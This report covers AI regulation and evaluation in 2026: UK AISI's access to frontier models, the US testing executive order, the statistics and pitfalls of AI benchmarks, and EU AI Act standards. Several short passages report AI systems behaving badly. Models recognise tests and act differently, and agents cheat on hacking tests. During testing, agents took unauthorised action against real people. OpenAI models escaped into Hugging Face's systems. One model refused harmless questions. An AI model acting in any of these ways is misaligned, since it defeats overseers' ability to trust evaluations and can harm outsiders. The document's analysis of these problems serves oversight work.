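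AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to get access to Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. It judged Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. Wiggin's *Cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses* describes how two ministers used that finding in a letter warning businesses about AI-assisted attacks. Few government bodies turn evidence into advice that quickly. The letter, *AI cyber threats* by Kendall and Jarvis (2026), is dated 15 April, the same month as the announcement.

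The AI Security Institute (AISI) can also compare companies. It reported on its website that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The result matters to governments because a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

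But all this depends on access that AISI cannot demand. In early September 2026 Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic withheld a second model later that month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. By then the White House wanted US officials to review new models before AISI did, "because they're American companies", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

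The White House dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister then said that AISI would keep its early access, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. AISI's staff had fewer models to test in September than in August, although they were no less skilled. A decision made in Washington restored their access.

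### The US executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models on 2 June 2026. He had refused to sign an earlier version on 21 May, saying he did not want to endanger the US lead over China. Under the order, the government asks developers to let it examine some models before release, but participation is voluntary.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process. National security agencies build a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold and count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks the developer for access to the model for up to 30 days before its release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners get the model before the public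 does so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

Thirty days is less than some in the industry had expected (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The order covers only hacking, and thirty days may be enough for that, given that AISI reported on Mythos within six days of its announcement. It would be short for studies that need human volunteers or laboratory work, but the order doesn't cover those. The White House stressed that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

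Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step. They had good reason to support it, since it offers them government help with security and lets them decline. Critics object to how much power it gives one official. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the NSA director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Juan Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, worried that the government could use this discretion against companies it is in conflict with. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon at the time.

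The federation proposes bringing in research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on developers for money. Using them would add expertise faster than hiring would, but it would not make the test results public. The tests are classified and CAISSI has stopped publishing, so outsiders have little evidence of what the order has achieved.

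### Secondments and expert panels

Secondments temporarily bring people from companies into government. The UK and Singapore run such schemes, and Canada aims to bring 50 outside leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields into its public service. Secondees can be useful within weeks because they already know how companies build and test their systems.

Secondees take their knowledge with them when they leave. Von Knebel warns that borrowed expertise can make a regulator more dependent over time unless the regulator trains its own staff in the process. A ban on returning to industry for a year or two would reduce conflicts of interest but also put off some of the people governments most want.

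Expert panels are cheaper and quicker to set up, but their influence depends on who sits on them and whether anyone follows their advice. An EU expert group that wrote ethics guidelines for AI in the late 2010s had only four ethicists among its 52 members. The final text left out proposed "red lines" against autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens because industry members wanted a more positive vision.

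The AI Act's Scientific Panel has a more formal role. Its 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office to serious risks, and the office can appoint them to evaluate models. The panel has little record to judge, because it had only recently met for the first time when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Its capacity may also be limited. If each expert gave two days a month, their time would add up to only about six full-time employees.

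### Powers to demand access

The AI Office can now demand documents and access to models, and fine developers who refuse, but it has about 40 safety staff to make use of that access. AISI has many of the skilled testers but cannot demand access.

By early October, Voss had said that enforcement under the new powers was "not on the level" he wanted. It is also unclear whether those powers cover every incident. The New York Times found that the AI Act might not apply to the July escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

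Two months is too soon to call the powers a failure. Christoph compares them with the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law taking effect, and later against several other platforms. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they made platforms take the law more seriously. He suggests that the AI Office start by asking every company that signed the AI Act's code of practice to show how it keeps its commitments.

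### Making the developer prove its case

Regulators may not need to close the expertise gap. Drug regulators do not need to be able to invent drugs, because they require the manufacturer to show that a drug is safe and effective, and refuse approval if the evidence is too weak. A regulator could treat AI developers the same way. If missing evidence counted against the developer, companies would have a strong reason to share what they know, and the regulator would not need to match their researchers' expertise or their salaries.

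An official can judge a language model without being able to train one, but someone still has to decide what would count as proof and notice when a company has not provided it.

Suppose a regulator requires a model to refuse at least 95 out of 100 dangerous requests. A model that refuses 92% of such requests on average would pass about 18% of the time by luck. If the company tried ten different sets of 100 requests and submitted only the best result, its chance of passing would be about 86%. The regulator could prevent this by choosing the requests itself, or by asking how many sets the company had tried. To do either, it would need someone who understands how tests can mislead, but that person wouldn't need the skill to build a model.

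The same applies to the sepsis model that hospitals use. Its developer could truthfully quote a high accuracy figure, but a good reviewer would ask which patients the calculation left out. New York State auditors found many more apparent breaches of New York City's law on hiring software than the city's agency had found at the same companies.

The regulator also has to repeat some of the tests, since it cannot otherwise know whether the company ran them properly. The US aviation regulator let Boeing certify much of its own work, and von Knebel argues that this is why serious safety problems in the 737 MAX went undetected. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

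For AI, repeating a company's tests may not be enough. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, so a regulator could repeat the test perfectly and get the same misleading result. AISI is studying this problem. To reject such evidence, a regulator needs people who can explain why the test is unreliable and what the developer should do instead. That takes a smaller team than the developer's, but some members would have to be as good as the developer's own testers.

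## Why is it so hard to write a standard test for an AI system?

A standard test should give roughly the same result whoever runs it, and the result should predict how the system will behave in use. Many tests of AI systems do neither. Changing the settings can move a score by tens of points, and a high score may not reflect the ability the test is named after. Ruling out rare failures can take tens of thousands of trials. Public bodies and researchers published several new tests and methods in 2026, but the main public ones have no pass mark.

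### What a testing standard has to settle

Canada's flammability test for dolls leaves a laboratory very little to decide. A comparable test for AI would have to specify six things. The table shows them for the hiring tool, using invented figures.

| What the standard settles | Example for the hiring tool | What a company could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| The property measured | Whether CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name get the same score | Measure accuracy and call the result "fairness" |
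| The procedure | The tester writes 2,000 pairs of CVs, keeps them secret and runs each pair once | Try several sets of CVs and report the best result |
| The version and setting | The version, instructions and scoring scale that the supermarket chain uses | Test a more careful version than customers get |
| The uncertainty | A 95% margin of error with every result | Present a lucky result as a precise one |
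| The pass mark | An average gap between names of at most one point out of 100 | Decide afterwards that the result was good enough |
| Who may run the test | A laboratory with no financial interest in the result | Mark its own work |

These depend on each other. A strict pass mark achieves little, for example, if the company can choose which version to test.

Exams for people have a common reference work, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three US professional associations publish. Under these standards, test makers should define what the test measures, gather evidence that it measures this in the people who will take it, keep conditions consistent, and look for bias and error. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found no widely adopted equivalent in machine learning. Software exists for running a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks for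 scoring models) consistently, but there is no agreed method for building one or for showing that it measures what its makers claim.

Laws and official guidance generally don't specify which tests to use. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but doesn't name any. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) found the same pattern in US guidance, including the Food and Drug Administration's. El Filali and Bedar think regulators leave out the details deliberately, because detailed rules about such a fast-moving field would soon be out of date. New York City's law on hiring software is an exception, because it prescribes a formula for measuring bias.

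### When a score does not measure what it claims to

A test is valid if the evidence supports the way people interpret its scores. Much of the validity of exams for people comes from what we can already assume about the people who take them. A law graduate who passes the bar exam almost certainly knows that lawyers must not invent cases, so the exam hardly needs to test this. We can't assume the same of a chatbot that passes. Language models have done well on the bar exam, but a US federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

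Psychologists have a way to check whether a test works for a new group. They often model a person's answer to each question as

answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise

A question's loading is how strongly the answer reflects the trait being measured, such as extraversion. A test can fairly compare two groups only if members with the same level of the trait tend to give the same answers, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. If the loadings for language models differ from those for people, the same score means different things for each.

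Personality questionnaires can give misleading results when an AI system answers them. Suppose a questionnaire has equal numbers of statements like "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People rate their agreement from 1 to 5, and the scorer reverses the scale for the quiet statements. A program that answers 4 to everything gets 4 for each talkative statement and 2 for each quiet one, so its average is 3. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 across five traits. The program's score would look like an ordinary person's, although its answers contain no information about personality. Sühr and an earlier team observed this kind of pattern in real language models.

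Comparisons between models can depend on how many questions a benchmark has on each subject. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. A model that improved by 10 points in law would raise its average over all the questions in those two subjects by 8.5 points, while the same improvement in chemistry would raise it by only 1.5. Some researchers say MMLU measures "general intelligence", but nothing about general intelligence justifies giving law almost six times the weight of chemistry.

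Even experts on the same risk can mean different things by the same word. "Uplift" usually means the extra help a person gets from AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several definitions. The research organisation RAND counts any improvement in human performance, the UK's AISI has used the word for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another. A regulator could not combine "uplift" results from all three.

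A model's behaviour during a test can also make its score misleading. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. If an agent finds the answer in a file instead of breaking into the target, its score overstates its skill. Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently.

Benchmarks have a good record of ranking models. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks from scratch, the models' scores changed considerably but their order did not. Sühr and colleagues accept this, but point out that the order is reliable only among models with the same training data. A stable order helps a customer choose between two products, but a regulator applying a pass mark needs the score itself to be right.

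### How many questions are enough?

Suppose the hiring tool correctly assesses 90 CVs out of 100. If those 100 are a random sample of the CVs it will meet, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.059

or about six percentage points. The tool's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. Halving the margin takes four times as many CVs, and a margin of one point takes about 3,500.

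The margin also affects the pass mark. If a standard required the whole range to lie above 90%, a tool would need to score 95% on a test of 100 questions, but only about 92% on a test of 1,000. A standard therefore needs to specify the number of questions as well as the pass mark.

Testing for rare failures takes far more trials than testing for common ones. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that a system gives dangerous advice less than once in 10,000 conversations. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials would be 0.9999 to the power *n*. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is 29,956, so the regulator needs about 30,000 trials with no failures. One failure would raise the number to about 47,000. If a person took a minute to check each conversation, checking 30,000 would take 500 hours.

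Researchers also disagree about how confident to be. For new claims about cause and effect, the guidelines for randomised trials set a threshold of 0.5%, ten times stricter than the usual 5%. At that threshold, the regulator would need about 53,000 trials. AISI has released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough, which saves money when a system is clearly good or clearly bad at a task. But it can't shorten this kind of test for a system that never fails, because each further success adds little evidence.

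The trials also have to be independent. Asking the same question 30,000 times would show only that the system can handle that question. Writing 30,000 different questions takes a lot of work, and if an AI system writes them, they may all resemble one another in ways that nobody notices.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that shows how much depends on the choice of measure. They collected questions that are easy for people but that models sometimes get wrong. In one, a model looks at a picture and counts the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The team wrote four close variants of each original question, for example with different names or a different layout, to make a family of five. They kept a family only if at least three out of four people solved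 its original question, and they later dropped one variant from each. The final test has 136 families of four questions, or 544 in all.

The team asked 18 models each question six times. From the six answers, they estimated how often a model would be right in a single try, and how often it would be right in all 16 tries at a family of questions, four per question. The second measure is severe, because if a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is only one in three.

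| Model | Correct in a single try | Correct in all 16 tries | Margin of error for all 16 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% | ±4.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 85.8% | ±5.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% | ±7.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% | ±7.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 18.6% | ±6.0 |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every try. If a standard set the pass mark at 90%, 12 of the 18 models would pass on the first measure. Only GPT-6.2 Astra would pass on the second, and its margin of error extends below 90%.

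Some drop is inevitable, because small error rates add up over repeated tries. At 97% per try, 16 independent tries would all succeed only 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions it got right only sometimes. A deployer can reduce the inconsistent errors by asking several times and taking the most common answer, but this doesn't help with questions the model always gets wrong.

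The results do not show that the models are less reliable than people. On the original questions in the final test, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody measured how consistently one person answers the same question. The questions are also unusually hard for AI, because the team kept only those that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. A model that scores 86% on this test may do much better on ordinary office work.

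The test supports the warning about using human exams for AI. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. People found counting objects easy, but it was among the models' weakest tasks. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. An examiner who judged difficulty by human experience would rank many of the questions incorrectly for the models.

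### How the set-up changes the score

A model's test results depend partly on how someone chooses to present the questions. El Filali and Bedar describe how an extra space, or a missing marker at the start of the text, can greatly change a model's results. For agents, the task description matters too. If it doesn't say where to save a file but the marking program checks only one folder, the score depends partly on whether the agent happens to pick that folder.

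Many models can also put more or less effort into a problem before they answer. In Kelly and colleagues' test, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Gemini 4 Neon by almost seven points on the 16-try measure when both used their highest effort setting. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell by at least 18 points while Gemini 4 Neon's barely changed, which put Gemini clearly ahead. Both comparisons are correct, so a standard would have to specify which one counts. It could not just require "high" effort, because companies name and design their settings differently.

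This effect is particularly important in tests for dangerous abilities. AISI found that letting agents use more computing power changed how capable they appeared, how hard a task they could complete and how fast AI seemed to be progressing. A tester with a small budget could therefore conclude that a model is safe when a well-funded criminal could make it do much more. Testers also have to decide which tools to give a model. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no web search or way to run code, which tests the model by itself but differs from how many people use one.

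Examiners also have to decide how to mark refusals. In the same exam, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless. The team counted refusals as failures, and the model scored 63.0% on the 16-try measure. It would have scored 67.4% if they had counted refusals as correct. In a test of dangerous chemistry, a refusal might be what the examiner wants.

Human markers are slow, so testers often use another AI model to mark answers. El Filali and Bedar warn that the results then reflect the marker's biases. The marker in Humanity's First Exam did well. A second model, from a different company, found that about 0.3% of all answers might have been wrongly marked down. That error rate hardly matters for a score of 90%, but in the 30,000 trials above it would make a perfect system appear to fail about 90 times, and people would have to check each apparent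 failure.

### Keeping the questions secret

If a test's questions and answers are online, a model may have seen them in training, so a high score may reflect memorised answers. Companies can also deliberately train for a popular benchmark. Test makers usually guard against this by keeping the questions secret. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private.

But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. After checking that people could solve the questions, Kelly's team audited 251 families and threw out 115, almost half, because of faults such as ambiguous wording or a wrong official answer. Outsiders can't do such an audit on questions they aren't allowed to see. One compromise would be to let a few independent experts inspect the private questions under a confidentiality agreement.

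The US government has been much more secretive about its framework for voluntary tests of advanced models. The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final, but did not release the document or the measures it uses, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The government later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Hiding the questions of a hacking test can be justified, since they could help attackers as well as developers. The reason for hiding the general method is less clear, and outsiders who don't know the method cannot judge what a pass would mean.

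### Different settings and new versions

Results depend on the setting, as they did with the sepsis model, so a test has to begin with a description of where and how people will use the system. In *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026) propose a way to do this, using the example of a chatbot that advises the public during a measles outbreak.

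Experts first write down who will use the chatbot and what it is for. They then set requirements, such as that its answers must not increase disease transmission. That is too vague to test, so they break it down into checks that can be answered "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". One check is whether the chatbot asks about a person's vaccination status when it doesn't know it. They weight each check by how much harm a failure could do. Suppose the vaccination check has a weight of nine and the only other check, whether the chatbot asks for the patient's name, has a weight of one. A test that covers only names would cover half of the checks but 10% of the total weight.

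Hollek and colleagues also want tests to be run by an organisation separate from the one whose system is being tested, at least when the results are binding. They work for or with an organisation that carries out such evaluations. Their method is thorough, but experts have to approve the requirements, the test plan and the final report for every setting. A supermarket chain could probably afford that for its hiring tool. A small shop that uses the same tool would have to rely on someone else's test.

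Updates to an AI system can make its test results obsolete. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on the 16-try measure in Humanity's First Exam, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%, so a certificate for the first would have been a poor guide to the second. Humanity's First Exam finished collecting questions in late July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models in its results came out after that. Google withdrew another model before it could be tested and redirected its users to a newer one.

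Changes in AI models cause the most trouble for slow studies, such as randomised trials, in which researchers give AI to some volunteers but not to others and compare how well they do. These trials are the best way to learn whether AI helps people to do something, including something dangerous. But a developer may update the model halfway through, and volunteers in the comparison group may secretly use AI at home. The guidelines for such trials advise researchers to use the same version of the model throughout and check which AI tools each volunteer uses. This makes the result more reliable, but the public may be using a different model by the time it appears.

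### What was available by the end of 2026

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete picture of current practice. The researchers reviewed 52 papers on how to evaluate AI and used them to design a common format for reporting results, which they then applied to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the test, such as the amount of randomness in the model's answers or their maximum length. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a result.

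Where several organisations had published the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, since the team's threshold doesn't account for the margin of error, and a 100-question test can easily produce such gaps. But readers can't tell which differences are due to chance if the settings are missing. In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had tested the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders reported about a sixth of the basic settings and developers reported none.

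Evaluation Cards make such omissions visible, but they deliberately have no grades or pass marks. A company could fill in every field for a test that measures the wrong thing. AISI has since worked with the coalition behind the cards to make benchmark results reproducible (Ghosh, 2026, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible*).

In July, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, opened a platform that addresses leaked questions and self-marking. Data owners give NIST unpublished data and a task, developers submit their models, and NIST runs the tests. It plans to publish each model's score with a measure of uncertainty. Participation is voluntary, and the platform launched with only three tests and one model's results, according to NIST's road map (2026). The tests involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public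 safety. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually but has not given a date.

NIST has also drafted a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This suits a hospital or employer whose risks depend on its own setting. But if two hospitals build different tests, neither they nor a regulator can easily compare the results.

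CAISSI's main public contribution is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with Scale AI, which released it in October. It has 600 unpublished questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models usually answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous.

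It is not obvious what a good score on DualChem would be, because a more accurate model is more useful both to an honest chemist and to someone who wants to make a poison. The accuracy of the answers doesn't show how much a beginner could do with them in a laboratory. Measuring that would take a randomised trial. Scale leaves the policy decisions to the government. The company makes money by building tests and says it could produce similar ones for any subject, so it would benefit if the government ordered more.

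The UK has concentrated on methods. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, sets out the practices AISI considers most urgent, partly because some risks now appear while a model is still in development. AISI hopes to develop these practices with companies and says they could later inform formal standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". An international network of testing institutes, with ten members including the US, the UK and the EU, completed its first guide to best practice in July. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members were still discussing how to test agents.

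Testing AI agents can be dangerous. During one of AISI's routine hacking tests in 2026, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and has since tightened the security of its testing environment. A standard for such tests would therefore also need to set security requirements for the laboratories that run them, and fewer laboratories would qualify.

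### Would early standards lock in bad tests?

The best argument for waiting to put a test into law is that tests quickly become outdated. MMLU was once the leading test of professional knowledge, but the best models have now more or less solved it. A law that used a high MMLU score to decide which models need extra scrutiny would now cover nearly all of them, including many that pose little danger. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative, although some of the harder ones still are. Once a benchmark is in law, companies also have a stronger reason to train for it, and changing a law can take longer than building a new model.

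El Filali and Bedar favour benchmarks that today's models almost completely fail, because a benchmark that every model passes can't measure progress. This argument is weaker for tests of minimum safety, which can be useful even when nearly every product passes. A flammability test for dolls, for example, still keeps the occasional dangerous doll off the market. The same could be true of a test that checks whether a hiring tool treats names equally, provided the tester keeps writing new CVs.

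Having no standard also causes problems. A company can truthfully advertise 97% for a model that scores 86% on a stricter measure, or report results at the effort setting where its model beats a rival's. Buyers and regulators usually can't repeat the test to check. When laws require "state of the art" testing without defining it, a regulator may struggle to prove that a company's choice of test was inadequate.

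The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* suggest a way to get some of the benefits early. They set out how to build and justify an exam but let examiners write new questions each year. An AI standard could similarly require every published result to state the property measured, the procedure, the exact version and settings, the margin of error and the name of the tester. These requirements would not become outdated when a new model appears. They would also add little work, since a developer already has to choose the settings to run the test. Reuel and colleagues warn that few people fill in documentation forms voluntarily, so the requirement might need legal force, or software that records the details automatically.

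Setting pass marks early is risky. A mark that is too low gives dangerous systems official approval, and one that is too high keeps useful systems off the market. The right mark also depends on the use, since a chatbot that recommends films can be allowed to be wrong much more often than one that advises measles patients. A regulator could start with a few uses where the harm is well understood, and give each pass mark an expiry date so that someone has to review it. But each review would need people who understand the tests, and regulators have few of them.

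## Who writes AI standards, and why did the law arrive before them?

Private bodies write most European and international standards for AI, through committees of experts from companies, universities, public authorities and campaign groups. The EU relies on one such committee to write standards that explain what the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems mean in practice. The European Commission first asked for these standards in May 2023. The first one gained legal effect in October 2026, two months after the duties it supports were originally due to begin. By then the EU had postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

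### How a European standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies. The AI Act follows this pattern for high-risk systems. For example, it requires a hiring tool to be appropriately accurate, but leaves standards bodies to specify how a developer should choose an accuracy measure and test the tool.

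The European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, write European standards for AI. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which experts join through their national standards bodies. The table shows the steps from request to legal effect, and when the first AI Act standard reached each one. That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet the requirements.

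| Step | Who acts | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The European Commission | May 2023, replaced in 2025 |
| Committee draft | Experts in JTC 21's working groups | October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies, which collect comments from anyone interested | From late 2025 |
| Vote | National standards bodies | Closed 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption and publication | CEN and CENELEC | July 2026 |
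| Assessment | The European Commission | By October 2026 |
| Citation in the Official Journal | The European Commission | 14 October 2026 |

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that in a draft standard "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, so changing one word can turn a duty into advice. An annex matches the standard's clauses to the articles of the law that they support.

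Once a standard has been cited, a developer who follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Publication by CEN and CENELEC alone gives it no legal force. The European Commission describes the presumption as a shift in the burden of proof. If the maker of the hiring tool follows EN 18286, a regulator who thinks its quality management is inadequate has to show why. The presumption covers only the articles listed in the annex, so it would not help the company in a dispute about whether the tool's scores are accurate. Companies may also ignore the standard and prove compliance in their own way.

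### Rules for the company and tests for the product

A product standard, like Canada's flammability rule for dolls, describes a test that a laboratory can run on the product. A management-system standard describes how a company should organise itself, including who is responsible, what staff must write down and how managers review mistakes. An auditor can certify that a company meets this kind of standard without testing any of the company's products.

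The EU prefers to adopt international standards where it can, because writing a new one takes much longer. But the Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001, an international management-system standard, did not fit the AI Act because it has a different concept of risk and a different overall aim. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by the Commission's own scientists, explains that international AI standards tend to deal with risks to the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act aims to protect people's health, safety and rights. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects a few hundred applicants and none of them finds out, the mistake may cost the company almost nothing, but each applicant has lost the chance of a job.

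EN 18286's aim fits the Act, but it is still a management-system standard. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces part of the October 2025 draft, in which "quality" means compliance with everything the Act requires of developers. The clauses cover responsibilities, staff competence, data management, suppliers, changes to the system and reports of serious incidents. An annex covers consulting people about their fundamental rights, but it is "informative", which in a standard means guidance.

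The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards calls for reproducible tests and for requirements on a product's design and properties, not on a company's competence or resources. But the draft of EN 18286 has separate clauses on competence and resources. These clauses are hard to avoid because Article 17 of the Act requires developers to have a quality management system. The product tests will have to come from other standards, such as those on accuracy and robustness.

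Even those standards may set few thresholds. The Joint Research Centre doubts that they can set accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system, and expects them mainly to regulate how developers choose their own. Because the right threshold depends on how a system is used, Bisconti and Galisai propose general standards for the methods and a separate document for each sector that sets the thresholds. The hospital document, for instance, could set the minimum share of sick patients that a triage tool must detect.

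### From the first request to the first standard

The Commission's May 2023 request gave the committee 23 months, until April 2025, to write standards supporting the AI Act. The Act was not final for the first 14 of those months. It appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024, according to the committee secretariat's timeline in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025).

In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found basic problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together and what each one should cover. The Commission issued a new request that spring and moved the deadline to August 2026.

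The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in the same month, so the new timetable left no time for the Commission to assess the finished standards or for companies to apply them. EN 18286 later took 94 days from adoption to citation. At that pace, a standard adopted on 2 August 2026, the day the duties were due to begin, would have gained legal effect on 4 November.

By autumn 2025 the committee was in danger of missing the second deadline too. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes an exceptional shortcut that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on in October. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a final vote.

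The working groups would still see each draft and the public could still comment, but without a vote the committee would deal with those comments only in the standard's next version. If a trade union found a flaw during the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard with the flaw still in it. The Commission could then refuse to cite the standard, but that would cause further delay.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The EU had already decided to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties rather than wait for the remaining standards. Its Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July, six days before those duties would have begun (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The duties now start on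 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026 for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks. A text of the amendment that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May mentions the late standards in explaining the delay.

The Commission had asked for standards in ten areas, but when it cited EN 18286 in October, only one area had a standard with legal effect. The other nine include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) on logging and CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) on cybersecurity were still drafts in July.

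The missing standards also make EN 18286 less useful, because a quality system is a set of procedures for meeting the other requirements. For example, its October 2025 draft refers developers to the risk management standard for more on fundamental rights, but that standard was then only a working draft.

### Why the committee was slow

Standards committees usually write down methods that an industry already uses. Adam Leon Smith, who runs a public tracker of the AI Act standards, points out that the EU asked for standards in areas that had no established practice. The technical limits of AI tests made the standards even harder to write.

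JTC 21 also works by consensus, which does not require unanimity but does require the committee to try to resolve serious objections instead of simply outvoting them. The Joint Research Centre reported in 2024 that members often struggled to agree even on which new standards to write and what they should cover. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes later heated debates over the committee's working methods and participation rules, and attributes them to a tension between meeting the deadline and producing sound standards that most people accept.

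Consensus is harder to reach in a larger committee. JTC 21 has hundreds of experts from 35 countries, and Smith calls it the largest and most inclusive committee that anyone in the field has seen. Its secretariat says one difficulty is how many of them are new to drafting standards. So the broad participation that critics of standard-setting want probably slowed the work.

Standards bodies do not generally pay these experts. A large company can let an employee spend months on a draft, while academics, charities and small firms have to find the time and money themselves. The EU provides a little help through its StandICT programme, which has given over €7 million to more than 900 experts on digital standards of all kinds, or roughly €7,800 each.

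Engineers also faced political choices, such as how large a gap between men and women to allow in a hiring tool's results. If committee members disagree, they can keep arguing or settle for a vague text that lets each company choose and justify its own measure. A vague text is quicker to agree on, but the Joint Research Centre warned that a long list of abstract or open requirements would be "highly counterproductive".

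Companies have a financial interest in what the standards require, since a strict numerical limit could force a developer to redesign its product, while a duty to keep records would cost much less. Some companies may also have gained from the delay, because it led the EU to postpone their duties. That gives them a possible motive for slowing the work but is not evidence that they did. Many had good reason to want the standards quickly, because following a cited standard is usually the simplest way to comply.

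### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients.

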